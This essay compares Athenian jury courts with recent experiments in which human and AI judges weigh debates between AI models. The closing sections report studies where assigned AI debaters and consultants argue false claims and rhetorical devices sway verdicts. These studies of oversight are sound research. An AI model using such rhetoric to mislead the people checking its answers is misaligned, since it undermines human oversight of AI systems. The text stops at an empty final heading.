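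Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes, according to Plutarch and the *Lives*. Neither the exact count nor the size of the jury survives. He and Demosthenes had faced each other in court before, with a much closer result, so speaking skill alone is unlikely to explain the landslide. Demosthenes may have had the better legal case. The jurors may also have wanted to endorse his long resistance to Macedon, even though it had ended in defeat.

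Carawan (2019), in *How the "Crown Case" Came to Trial and Why*, thinks many jurors would have found the audit a hypothetical issue by 330, since Demosthenes had passed it years before. Carawan also argues that Ctesiphon's proposal had lapsed and that Demosthenes' supporters revived it, which forced Aeschines to renew his challenge. If so, the size of their victory partly reflects their choice of a favorable moment. Harris replies that the proposal had never expired, because the one-year limit applied to the Council's own decrees and not to its recommendations to the Assembly.

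Aeschines complained during the trial that Athenian courts now let the defendant act as prosecutor and made jurors vote on questions they had not come to decide. He had a point, since much of Demosthenes' speech *On the Crown* defends his own career and attacks Aeschines'. But Aeschines had raised the subject of Demosthenes' career himself by charging that Ctesiphon's proposal praised it falsely.

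### The penalty for winning less than a fifth

Aeschines left Athens after his defeat. One ancient account is that he refused to pay the 1,000-drachma fine, and another is that he suffered some further penalty. Carawan believes the Assembly had set a special penalty for this case. Harris argues that Aeschines faced the ordinary penalty, which was the fine and the loss of the right to bring public suits. For a politician who fought his rivals in court, losing that right could have been worse than the fine.

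The penalty was meant to discourage weak or malicious public suits, including those that sycophants brought in the hope that an innocent man would pay them to drop the charge. It also applied to a prosecutor who abandoned his case, since otherwise a sycophant could have filed a charge, taken his victim's money and withdrawn without risk. According to Theophrastus, the jurors in impeachments decided the penalty for a prosecutor who won too few votes.

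A prosecutor who lost paid no penalty if he had persuaded at least one juror in five. In the case of the man from Ios, the prosecutor got 100 of 499 votes, the minimum needed to avoid the penalty.

Large juries made the one-fifth rule a fairly reliable test. Suppose a quarter of all potential jurors would have found a prosecution convincing. With a random jury of 500, the prosecutor would fall short of the required 100 votes less than once in 200 trials. With a jury of twelve, he would need three votes and would fall short about two times in five, so the same rule would have punished many reasonable prosecutors for bad luck.

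However, the rule penalized prosecutors who failed to persuade the jury, even honest ones, and spared convincing liars. The large penalty also weighed more heavily on the poor. In a passage quoted in *Terrors of the Courtroom*, Demosthenes explains that the law offered several ways to proceed against a thief, so that a man who could not risk 1,000 drachmas could bring a private suit before an arbitrator instead. That option helped victims of theft, but not a poor citizen who wanted to prosecute a corrupt official on the city's behalf.

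There is little evidence of how well the penalty worked. In *Against Aristogeiton I*, Demosthenes describes a man who kept demanding the death penalty for people he had falsely accused, and who had failed to win a fifth of the jurors' votes. If this hostile description is accurate, the rule did not quickly stop a persistent offender. Carawan thinks the Athenians rarely enforced the penalties for reckless prosecution and that the usual penalties were no great burden. The fine was severe for a labourer, but a rich politician could have treated it as an expense.

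### Did the jurors follow the law?

Whether a verdict was wrong depends on the standard applied, and historians disagree about which standard the jurors used. Lanni argues that jurors often decided what counted as proper conduct, as well as what had happened and what the law required. They did not have to apply a law strictly or follow earlier verdicts. Many Athenian laws were vague, so litigants argued about a law's purpose and merits as well as its meaning.

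Lanni's example is Hyperides' speech for Epicrates, who bought the debt-ridden perfume business. Epicrates was in love with an enslaved boy and had wanted to buy freedom for him, his father and his brother. The seller, Athenogenes, persuaded him to buy all three outright instead, together with the shop they ran and its debts. Epicrates admitted that he had barely listened while Athenogenes read out the contract. The law treated voluntary agreements as binding and stated no exception for a buyer who was in love and had not paid attention. The jurors therefore had to choose between holding Epicrates to his bargain and punishing Athenogenes for taking advantage of him.

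Lanni argues that this kind of decision helps explain why so many men volunteered for jury service even though a single vote almost never changed the result. They enjoyed passing judgment on rich men and on public standards of behaviour. That is a plausible reason for volunteering, but it does not show that they weighed the evidence carefully.

Harris thinks juries mostly tried to apply the law, as their oath required. He separates what a statute said from what a litigant claimed it said, then looks for inscriptions or other texts that show how the Athenians normally used the statute. By this method, the verdict in the Crown case looks legally correct as well as political.

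The same method shows how freely speakers misused the law. Demosthenes wrote *Against Aristocrates* for a prosecutor called Euthycles, who was challenging a decree that protected the general Charidemus. The decree made anyone who killed Charidemus *agogimos*, a word that normally meant "subject to extradition". Euthycles told the jurors it meant that the killer's captors could torture him or hold him for ransom. He also argued that the decree was illegal because it singled out one man, but the rule he cited applied only to permanent laws. Athenian decrees routinely singled people out, for example to grant them citizenship. Jurors who wanted to follow the law had to recognize without help that both arguments were wrong.

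Lanni notes that even scholars who stress the rule of law, Harris among them, accept that vague statutes left jurors a lot of room for interpretation. So the two positions differ mainly over what jurors did when a law was clear and its result seemed unfair. Lanni thinks they could set the law aside, and points to Euphiletus, who seems afraid of a conviction even though the law let him kill an adulterer caught in the act. His apparent fear is good evidence that a litigant thought jurors might ignore a statute, but weaker evidence that they did, because we don't know the verdict and he may have been more worried that they would believe he had set a trap.

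Lanni's view fits the case of Leocrates better, while the Crown trial lends support to Harris' view. Neither verdict can settle the argument, since a juror could have voted the same way for legal or moral reasons. If Lanni is right, though, some cases had no correct verdict, and the jury was instead helping to set a public standard.

Lanni compares this system with modern American trials, where jurors are supposed to establish facts and are often not allowed to learn what sentence will follow. The jurors who convicted Gary Ewing of stealing three golf clubs did not know that his earlier convictions meant a sentence of 25 years to life. Athenian jurors could usually consider the consequences, but this also gave a skilled speaker more ways to distract them from the charge.

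### The costs and benefits of excluding experts

In *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise*, the economists Fleck and Hanssen (2011) treat the courts as a choice between expert and amateur decision-makers. Experts know more, so a city that relies on them can write detailed laws and enforce complicated contracts. But they can also use their knowledge to tilt decisions in their own favour. Amateurs make more mistakes, but they weigh costs and benefits much as an ordinary citizen would. In this model, a city should prefer amateurs when the experts' self-interest would do more harm than the amateurs' ignorance.

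Fleck and Hanssen reject the idea that Athens used amateurs because life there was simple. Merchants made elaborate loan contracts with terms that depended on later events, and the courts had to handle the disputes. The Athenians also chose to weaken the Areopagus as their society grew more complex. They valued skill in medicine, architecture and mathematics, so they did not distrust all experts.

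Paying the juries was expensive. Fleck and Hanssen estimate that jury pay came to 20 to 40 talents a year, and that one talent was ten to twenty years' income for a skilled worker. The Athenians also gave up much of the specialized legal knowledge that a professional judge would have built up. They partly compensated by drawing on expertise that already existed in the city and by giving private citizens reasons to gather evidence.

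Fleck and Hanssen conclude that the courts worked very effectively. Their best evidence is that Athens became a rich trading city, which would have been difficult if merchants could not rely on its courts at all. But Athens also had silver mines, a powerful navy and a good harbour, so we cannot infer from its wealth how often juries decided correctly. The courts also excluded experts less completely than their model implies, because speechwriters could legally sell their skill to one side while the jurors had no expert of their own. Some cases may have had both problems, with self-interested experts shaping the arguments and amateurs making the decision.

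### Why there is no accuracy rate

Historians cannot calculate how often Athenian juries were right, because they have neither a fair sample of trials nor an independent way of knowing the correct verdict in each. The known cases mostly involve famous men, unusual votes or speeches that later readers admired.

The execution of Socrates cannot show how often the juries were right. Suppose the courts decided only one case on each of the roughly 13,000 days they sat between about 409 and 322 BC. If they decided 99% of those cases correctly, they still made 130 mistakes, and the conviction of Socrates could have been one of them. If they decided only 60% correctly, they made 5,200 mistakes, and the surviving record might look much the same.

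In 406 BC the Athenian Assembly condemned the generals who had won the sea battle of Arginusae because they had failed to rescue shipwrecked sailors. It tried them as a group and in anger, without the procedures of a jury court. Critics of Athenian justice often cite the case, but it is evidence about what a crowd of citizens could do and does not belong in a count of jury errors.

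## What contemporaries said about the jurors

Historians have no accuracy rate for the courts, so they rely on what people at the time thought of them, and none of the main witnesses was neutral. Aristophanes wrote comedies to win prizes and had a long feud with Cleon, the politician whom the old jurors in *Wasps* admire. Isocrates wanted Athens to give power back to the Areopagus. Plato had seen a jury condemn his teacher, Socrates. Aristotle came from northern Greece and lived in Athens as a resident foreigner, so he could not sit on a jury.

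Praise of the jurors is no more reliable. In the 340s BC a man fighting to keep his citizenship told them that the courts rightly had more authority than the Council or the Assembly. Stoa's *Dēmos*, an online guide to the democracy, describes this as not much of an exaggeration, but he had reason to flatter the jurors because he needed their votes.

### Who turned up

In about 355 BC Isocrates complained that citizens were drawing lots outside the courts to find out whether they would have enough to live on. He wrote that the same men danced at festivals in golden robes and spent the winter in clothes he would rather not describe. He was arguing that Athens had declined, so he may well have exaggerated. He did not claim in this passage that hungry men judged badly.

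Aristophanes staged *Wasps* in 422 BC. The hero, Philocleon ("Love-Cleon"), is so addicted to jury service that his son locks him in the house. A chorus of old jurors, dressed as wasps, comes to collect him before dawn. A boy in the group asks his father how they will buy lunch if the court does not sit that day.

Philocleon explains what he enjoys about jury service. Powerful men wait for him at the court railings and beg, and one gives him the soft hand that stole public money. Litigants plead poverty, tell jokes and bring in their crying children. He boasts that jurors can ignore a dead man's will and marry his heiress to whoever begs best, and that nobody can call them to account for it.

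His son answers that the jurors receive 150 talents a year out of a revenue of nearly 2,000, and that politicians pocket the rest. The 150 talents is right only if all 6,000 jurors sat 300 days a year, whereas Hansen's estimates for the next century imply an average of 44 to 75 days each. Aristophanes presents the jurors as dupes of Cleon, so the play attacks politicians at least as much as jurors. The jokes suggest that Athenians pictured a typical juror as old, poor and fond of power, but they can't show how many jurors were like that.

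Lanni thinks jury pay was too low to explain why so many men volunteered. The three obols a juror earned were worth half a day's wage at the end of the fifth century but only a fifth to a third of one by the later fourth. The city doubled its pay for attending the Assembly between about 390 and the 320s but never raised jury pay, apparently because enough men still came. Robert Sing, whom Lanni cites, thinks money was still the main attraction and that its falling value made juries less diverse but still left enough jurors.

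Some scholars think the pay became so low that most jurors were middle or upper class, while others think a little cash still appealed to farmers and to men too old to work.

Lanni doubts that many jurors served out of a sense of obligation. Nobody had to volunteer, litigants who listed their services to the city never mentioned jury duty, and it does not appear on any surviving tombstone. However, some Athenians were buried with their jury tickets, which suggests they were proud of serving. The litigants' omission is also weak evidence, since having been a juror would hardly have impressed an audience of several hundred jurors.

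Jurors may also have served for the company, which the chorus of *Wasps* clearly enjoy. The daily draw introduced later would have made this harder by sending some friends to different courts. Lanni's preferred explanation, that jurors enjoyed judging the rich, fits Philocleon well. But Philocleon is a comic character, and Aristophanes disliked Cleon, the politician Philocleon admired.

Whatever the men's reasons for volunteering, a lottery could only reproduce the mix of those who came. If, to use invented figures, a third of eligible citizens were old and poor, and they were three times as likely as the rest to volunteer, they would make up 60% of the men at the entrance and about 60% of an average jury. A larger jury would match the volunteers more closely but be no more representative of the citizens who had stayed at home.

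### Plato on what a jury can learn

Plato's criticism is about knowledge. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates leads Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric from Sicily, through a short argument:

1. Teaching persuades people, and so does a speech that merely makes them believe something.
2. A belief can be false but knowledge cannot, so these are two kinds of persuasion.
3. Nobody could teach such a large crowd such important matters in so short a time.
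4. A speaker in court therefore produces belief about right and wrong, and not knowledge.

The third step depends on the time available and the number of listeners, so a jury of 500 philosophers would have the same problem. Gorgias replies that Athens built its walls and dockyards on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians, not craftsmen. This is a fair reply, because laymen had evidently made some good decisions after being persuaded. But anyone could see whether a dockyard worked, which was not true of a verdict.

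Socrates is ruder about the listeners later in the dialogue. He says that an orator does not need to know his subject, only a trick for convincing ignorant people that he knows more than an expert. Socrates adds that if he were ever on trial, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a pastry-cook before a jury of children.

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato uses the courts to argue that knowledge is not the same as true belief. In Socrates' example, a speaker cannot teach jurors, in the time the water-clock allows, exactly what happened in a robbery or an assault that they did not see, but he can persuade them. If he persuades them of the truth, they reach a correct verdict by hearsay about something that only an eyewitness could know, so they have a true belief without knowledge.

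The two reasons Socrates gives here do not fit together well. Longer trials would let jurors learn the truth if the water-clock is the problem, but not if only an eyewitness can know what happened. The philosopher Nawar reports that other specialists, including Myles Burnyeat, find a gross inconsistency in the passage, but argues that it is worth reading more closely.

Plato concedes in this passage that jurors can get the right answer. In the *Meno*, he also grants that a man with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as a man who knows it. A city that wanted correct verdicts could have been content with true beliefs, but a skilled speaker could produce a false belief by the same means, and the jurors would feel just as sure of it. The judge of an AI debate is in the same position if he picks the right answer but cannot check the steps that led to it.

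Plato often returned to the time limit. Cammack (2015) points out in *Plato and Athenian Justice* that a question in the *Theaetetus*, "Are we to fix the limits of truth by the clock?", alludes to the courts, because speakers had strict limits only there. In the *Apology*, Socrates tells the jurors that he would have convinced them if Athens, like some other cities, had spread capital trials over several days. Plato had a personal reason to believe this, and nobody can test it.

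Cammack also argues that Plato modelled justice on the homicide courts, the only courts where Athenians assumed there was a right answer regardless of what the judges thought. This seems too strong for a case of assault, since Conon either hit Ariston or did not. It is more convincing for Ctesiphon's proposal to crown Demosthenes. If there was no fact about whether Demosthenes deserved the crown, the jurors lacked no knowledge that Plato could have asked them to have.

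### Silence, noise and hired pleaders

The Laws, Plato's last work, sets out a legal code for an imaginary city and contains his most practical criticism of the courts. He writes that a judge who sits silent and adds nothing to what the parties have told him will never decide well, so it is hard for a large body to judge well, or for a small one of poor ability. He says judges need time and repeated questioning to make the dispute clear. In a later book of the work, he complains about courts that hide their opinions and vote in silence, and says it is even worse when they roar praise or blame at each speaker like a theatre audience. Both complaints fit his view that judges should question the parties, since judges who vote in silence or shout are not doing so.

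In Plato's procedure for capital crimes, the judges question the parties, put their seals on the written record and leave it on the altar of Hestia. They meet again the next day to do the same, and vote only after three such sittings. His highest court for private disputes would consist of chosen officials who voted openly. Anyone could accuse one of them of deliberately giving an unjust verdict, so they would not have had the freedom from scrutiny that Philocleon enjoyed.

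Plato's *Laws* keeps courts chosen by lot in every tribe, because people who have no part in judging feel they have no share in the city at all. Plato gives this as a political reason and does not claim that such courts would judge better.

Plato was much harsher on speechwriters and advocates. Pleading for others would be a fine thing, he writes, if it had not acquired a bad name from an art sold as a way to win any case, just or unjust. Anyone who tried to weaken just arguments in the judges' minds, or helped someone else do it, could be tried by the select judges. If he did it out of ambition, they would bar him from the courts for a time, and put him to death for a second offence. If he did it for money, they would exile him permanently if he was a foreigner and put him to death if he was a citizen. Under this law Lysias, a foreigner, would have risked exile, and Demosthenes, a citizen,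 would have risked death. But to apply it, the select judges would have to know which arguments were just, and advocates confuse people about that.

Plato noticed that judges also influence the people they judge. He complained that audiences in Sicily and Italy chose the winning playwright by a show of hands, and he called the result ruin because poets had learned to write for their judges' bad taste. He was talking about the theatre, but speechwriters had the same incentive to please jurors.

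### How Aristotle could defend juries and complain about them

Aristotle gives several arguments in the *Politics* for letting the many decide, and Mirhady applies them to juries. People who are unimpressive individually may judge better together than a few good men, just as a dinner with dishes from many guests can be better than one provided by a single host. Each person notices a different part of a play or a piece of music, and between them they judge the whole. People can also judge work they could not do themselves. The man who lives in a house is a better judge of it than the builder, and a patient can tell whether a treatment has worked. Finally, a city that shuts most people out of its decisions fills up with enemies.

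The comparison with patients fits jurors poorly, because jurors rarely got such feedback. Aristotle also doubted that his argument held for every crowd, since he thought some people were hardly better than animals.

Cammack (2013) argues in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy* that modern readers have mistaken this defence for an early theory of the wisdom of crowds, when Aristotle was writing about the virtue of the multitude. Still, his examples of the dinner and the music suggest that he thought variety improved judgment. But he did not explain how men who were forbidden to confer would combine what each had noticed, except by adding up their votes.

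A few chapters later Aristotle adds that a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man, as a large body of water is harder to pollute. Corruption here includes bribery, but Mirhady thinks Aristotle mainly meant emotion. An angry man will judge badly, and a whole crowd is unlikely to lose its temper at once.

The opening of the *Rhetoric* seems to contradict this. Aristotle complains that handbooks on rhetoric teach speakers to arouse anger, envy and pity, which he compares to bending a ruler before using it. He says jurors decide on the spot and, because they are judging other people's affairs, listen for their own pleasure and give in to the speakers. He therefore wants the laws to settle as much as possible in advance, leaving the jurors to decide whether something happened. He approves of courts that forbid speakers to wander from the subject, as the Areopagus did.

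Mirhady offers two explanations. The first is that Aristotle may have meant the opening of the *Rhetoric* as a challenge for the rest of the book to answer, since the second part discusses emotions in great detail. The second is that Aristotle compares jurors with a lawgiver in the *Rhetoric*, who has plenty of time and no litigant in front of him, but with a single judge in the *Politics*. A large jury could easily be worse than a good lawgiver and better than a lone judge.

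That resolves most of the conflict, but Aristotle still seems too hopeful about anger. Suppose each of 501 jurors has a 55% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 99% of the time. If a speaker then makes all of them a little angrier, so that each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 1% of the time. A large jury cancels out mistakes that differ from juror to juror, but it magnifies mistakes that the jurors share. Speakers tried to give every listener the same feeling, and Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains how to do it.

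The complaints of Plato and Aristotle have different targets, so different changes would have been needed to meet them.

| Complaint | What it concerns | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can teach a crowd so quickly | Time limits and panel size | Longer trials, smaller panels |
| Jurors cannot know what they did not see | Any judge who relies on testimony | None |
| Jurors vote without asking questions | The procedure | Questioning by the judges |
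| Jurors roar at the speakers | Jurors | Order in court |
| Paid pleaders try to win unjust cases | Speakers | Penalties for pleaders |
| Speakers play on anger and pity | Speakers, and jurors who respond | A rule against irrelevance |

Plato's insult about the jury of children would still apply after all of these remedies, because it concerns the jurors' ignorance. But neither philosopher measured that ignorance or compared real juries with a panel of experts.

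### Heckling, gossip and the silent vote

Athenians called the uproar of a crowd interrupting a speaker *thorybos*. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates asks the jurors several times not to make a noise. Other speakers encouraged it. During the Crown trial, Demosthenes asked the listeners whether Aeschines was Alexander's friend or his hired man, and in the published speech he immediately tells Aeschines to hear what they are saying. Readers cannot tell how many people shouted, or whether they were jurors or bystanders.

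Jurors' shouting could correct false claims about the law, but it could also silence a man with a good case. Each juror also learned from the shouting what some of the others thought before he voted, so votes that looked independent may not have been.

Spectators and other citizens also put pressure on jurors. Aeschines warned a jury that citizens not in court would ask them how they had voted, and the speechwriter Dinarchus told another jury that bystanders were judging it as it judged the defendant. Lanni thinks this partly made up for the lack of any formal check on jurors. But the ballot was secret, so a juror could lie about his vote. This pressure would also have worked against a defendant whom the public already disliked.

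Cammack rejects the common modern view of Athens as a model of democracy by discussion, mainly because of how Greek authors used the verb *bouleuomai*, usually translated as "deliberate". Litigants often ended a speech by urging the jurors to do this well. The jurors were not supposed to confer, so the word must have meant thinking the case over. Athens also allowed no speeches at the second of two Assembly meetings in 346 BC about peace with Philip of Macedon, but an official decree and a sworn statement still used the verb for what the people did there.

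In small groups, the verb could mean talking, as when Demosthenes used it of envoys working out which of them should stay behind. But Cammack has found no passage about the Assembly where it must mean discussion. *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies* (Cammack 2020) calls the usual arrangement "guided" deliberation, in which a few advisers spoke and the audience reflected and decided. On this view, an Athenian who listened and voted without speaking had participated fully.

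The evidence about language is a good guide to what Athenians expected of a jury, but it does not prove that jurors kept quiet. Cammack accepts that they may have chatted while they queued to vote. Theophrastus joked about a talkative man who kept his fellow jurors from reaching a verdict.

People could also discuss a case before the trial. In a comment on *Cammack: Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, a reader named Andre objects that this account leaves out informal conversations in the Agora. Andre suspects that many small groups had already condemned Socrates as the teacher of Critias, with nobody there to defend him. No record of such conversations exists, but the suggestion is plausible for a notorious defendant. Even after Athens introduced the daily draw, jurors could have gossiped about all the famous cases.

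Some modern juries also vote without conferring. The economist Guha notes that in Brazilian criminal trials, seven jurors vote in secret, without consultation, and decide by simple majority. Plato wanted judges to question the parties, and Aristotle approved of forbidding judges to confer. Neither had seen the same case tried with and without discussion, so ancient opinion cannot settle whether the Athenians lost anything by leaving it out.

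## Experiments with lay people judging AI debates

Researchers who test AI debate usually pick questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judges get them right. They can also ask each judge the same question before and after the debate to see whether the arguments helped, but nobody can make either measurement for an Athenian jury.

In much of the early work, debaters argued over a reading comprehension question about a text that only they could see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experiments from 2023 and 2024, some with human judges and some with AI judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant's answer was wrong half the time. In the best-known of the three, by Khan and colleagues in 2024, people without expert knowledge reached up to 88% accuracy (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, *AI Debate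 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025).

Debates about a hidden text are easier to judge than most real disputes, because a debater can settle a point by quoting the right passage. Most later experiments have not used a hidden text.

### Scientific claims that few people know

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on topics unfamiliar to most people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, the country paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not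 viable.

Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of no more than 100 words each. In the aircraft debate, one copy pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to work out which copy was making things up.

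The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed answers from 507 people. Judges in the main debate condition chose a statement, read one debate and chose again, while those in the consultancy condition questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. About half the participants began with a mistaken general idea about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

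| Procedure | Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the debate condition, the number of judges who answered correctly rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. This improvement was statistically significant, but the final score was not much better than the 46 expected from guessing. The group also started below chance, perhaps through bad luck, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

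The judges' changes of mind are better evidence than the totals. Only 4 of the 38 judges who were right before the debate switched to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the right one. If the debate had only prompted people to guess again, right and wrong answers would have changed at similar rates. They did in consultancy, where 18 of the 41 judges who started with the right answer switched, as did 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong one. The consultancy judges seem to have been unable to tell a truthful consultant from a misleading one.

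Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy slipped. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Consultancy judges could ask questions, as Plato wanted judges to do, while debate judges could only read. Reading an opponent's arguments therefore seems to have helped judges more than being able to ask questions, at least when they knew too little to ask good questions.

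Comparing debate with consultancy gives weaker evidence than comparing each group with its own starting point. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance with 80 or 90 people in each. The consultancy judges also started ten points higher than the debate judges, partly because more of them held the correct general belief.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related claims. Another 89 judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the score of judges who were asked about the claim they had read about. But this was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit carries over.

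AI judges benefited less reliably from the debates than human judges did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had less to teach them and more chances to mislead them.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues got the voting results by reanalysing their data, since nobody in the experiment took part in a vote. They sorted people who had read the same debate in different parts of the study into groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. The result is still informative because people who vote without conferring don't need to meet.

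The gain of more than 19 points looks larger than the gain for individual judges because a majority vote lowers accuracy that is below one half and raises accuracy that is above it. In the three conditions that supplied the votes, individual judges were right between 41% and 52% of the time before the debate and between 54% and 63% afterwards. If three judges each have a 58% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 62% of the time. The groups did almost exactly that well, so voting probably added only a few points to what a single judge could do after a debate.

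Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest score in the human experiments, but it produced the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. The difference was also two groups before the debate, so the number of groups with the right answer rose by 14 under both methods.

A shared mistake was harder to correct. In half the groups, most members had started with the wrong general belief. The majority in these groups was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% afterwards, a large improvement that still left it wrong more often than right. A bigger panel of similar people would be wrong more reliably, as would a large Athenian jury if all its members were a little angry.

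In another condition, two to four people met in an online chat room after reading the debate, with one of the researchers as a neutral coordinator. They talked for three to ten minutes and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. About one person in ten changed sides during the chat, and the switches to right and wrong answers almost cancelled out. Average confidence still rose by another five points.

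Accuracy also improved little when a person discussed the debate with two AI models, one defending each statement. It rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges had less consistent effects. When three copies of the same model had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in a minority often switched to the majority's answer even when they were right. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given the members of the mixed panels different personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

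These results mildly support the Athenian practice of voting without conferring. They cannot settle whether jurors should confer, because the chat rooms differed too much from an Athenian court. The participants were small groups of strangers who typed to one another for ten minutes, and they had little to share because they had all read the same short text. An Athenian jury had several hundred men, some of whom knew the law or the witnesses.

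### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views, whereas few have them about mirror life. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it, and asked them to judge specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. A person with mainstream views could still get such a claim wrong, such as the true statement that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

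Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

The paper's abstract lists the benefit of debate as 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures are leads over consultancy, and the smaller one was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate compared with their first answers. The difference between them arose in consultancy, where judges with mainstream beliefs lost about seven points and sceptics gained five. So the experiment is good evidence that debate can help people with strong opinions, but not that it helps people with mainstream beliefs more than it helps sceptics.

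Consultancy did the most harm when the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. This happened in 140 sessions, and judges kept the right answer in only about half of them. Judges with mainstream beliefs kept it in under 40% of theirs.

Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right than consultancy did. The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

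### When the AI is usually right

The consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time because researchers want equal numbers of honest and misleading sessions to compare. In ordinary use, though, people consult an AI system because it is right more often than they are. Debate could easily beat these consultants and still be less useful than a consultant that is usually right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic version in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An AI model was right about exactly three of the four, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. All of them could question the model freely, and half first read two arguments it had written, one for each possible answer.

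People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the other participants 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer would have beaten the average in both groups.

The arguments for both sides did help when the model was wrong, which is encouraging because that is when a person overseeing an AI system most needs help. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people who read both arguments gave less accurate confidence ratings overall. The procedure also wasn't a full debate, since neither argument answered the other.

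Some participants discovered the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. A more capable model that gave consistent answers would be harder to catch this way, as would an Athenian witness who only had to swear to a prepared statement.

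### Rhetoric in detective stories

All these experiments measured whether debate helps a judge find the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a debater's technique can change the verdict when the evidence stays the same.

For the experiment, AI models wrote 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had been most inclined to blame. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity. The side accusing the real culprit used the device in half of these debates, and the other side used it in the rest. The debaters were told not to invent facts.

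The researchers analysed the verdicts of 369 people, each of whom read one debate. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Verdicts moved in that direction for both true and false accusations.

The figure compares a debate in which one side uses a device with one in which neither does. Suppose a share *a* of judges choose the first speaker when that speaker uses a device, and a share *b* do so when the opponent uses it. The reported effect is (*a* − *b*)/2. Moving the device from one side to the other would therefore change the vote by twice the reported effect, or about 17 points.

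None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and each was based on only a fraction of the judges. There is good evidence that the devices worked as a group, but none that verbosity worked better than jargon or fallacies.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by trying each one on six AI models, keeping it only if the rhetorical device had won over at least one model and put off none. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The screening does resemble selection in practice, since speechwriters also kept the techniques that won cases, and training debaters against a judge would select for such techniques too.

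Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side had used a device. Of these, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Spotting a trick may protect a judge from it. However, participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a speaker biased once they have decided against him. The claims of inexperience in Athenian speeches suggest that their writers also saw visible skill as a disadvantage.

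Judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could therefore reflect an advantage to speaking first, or two of the mysteries could have been easier to solve.

Judges' accuracy may also depend on which evidence they focused on. Of the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on evidence such as motive or opportunity. This difference too could come from the stories, because physical evidence may have been more decisive in some than in others. Nobody has shown from these data that telling judges to look for physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

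### Why debate can help and still reward technique

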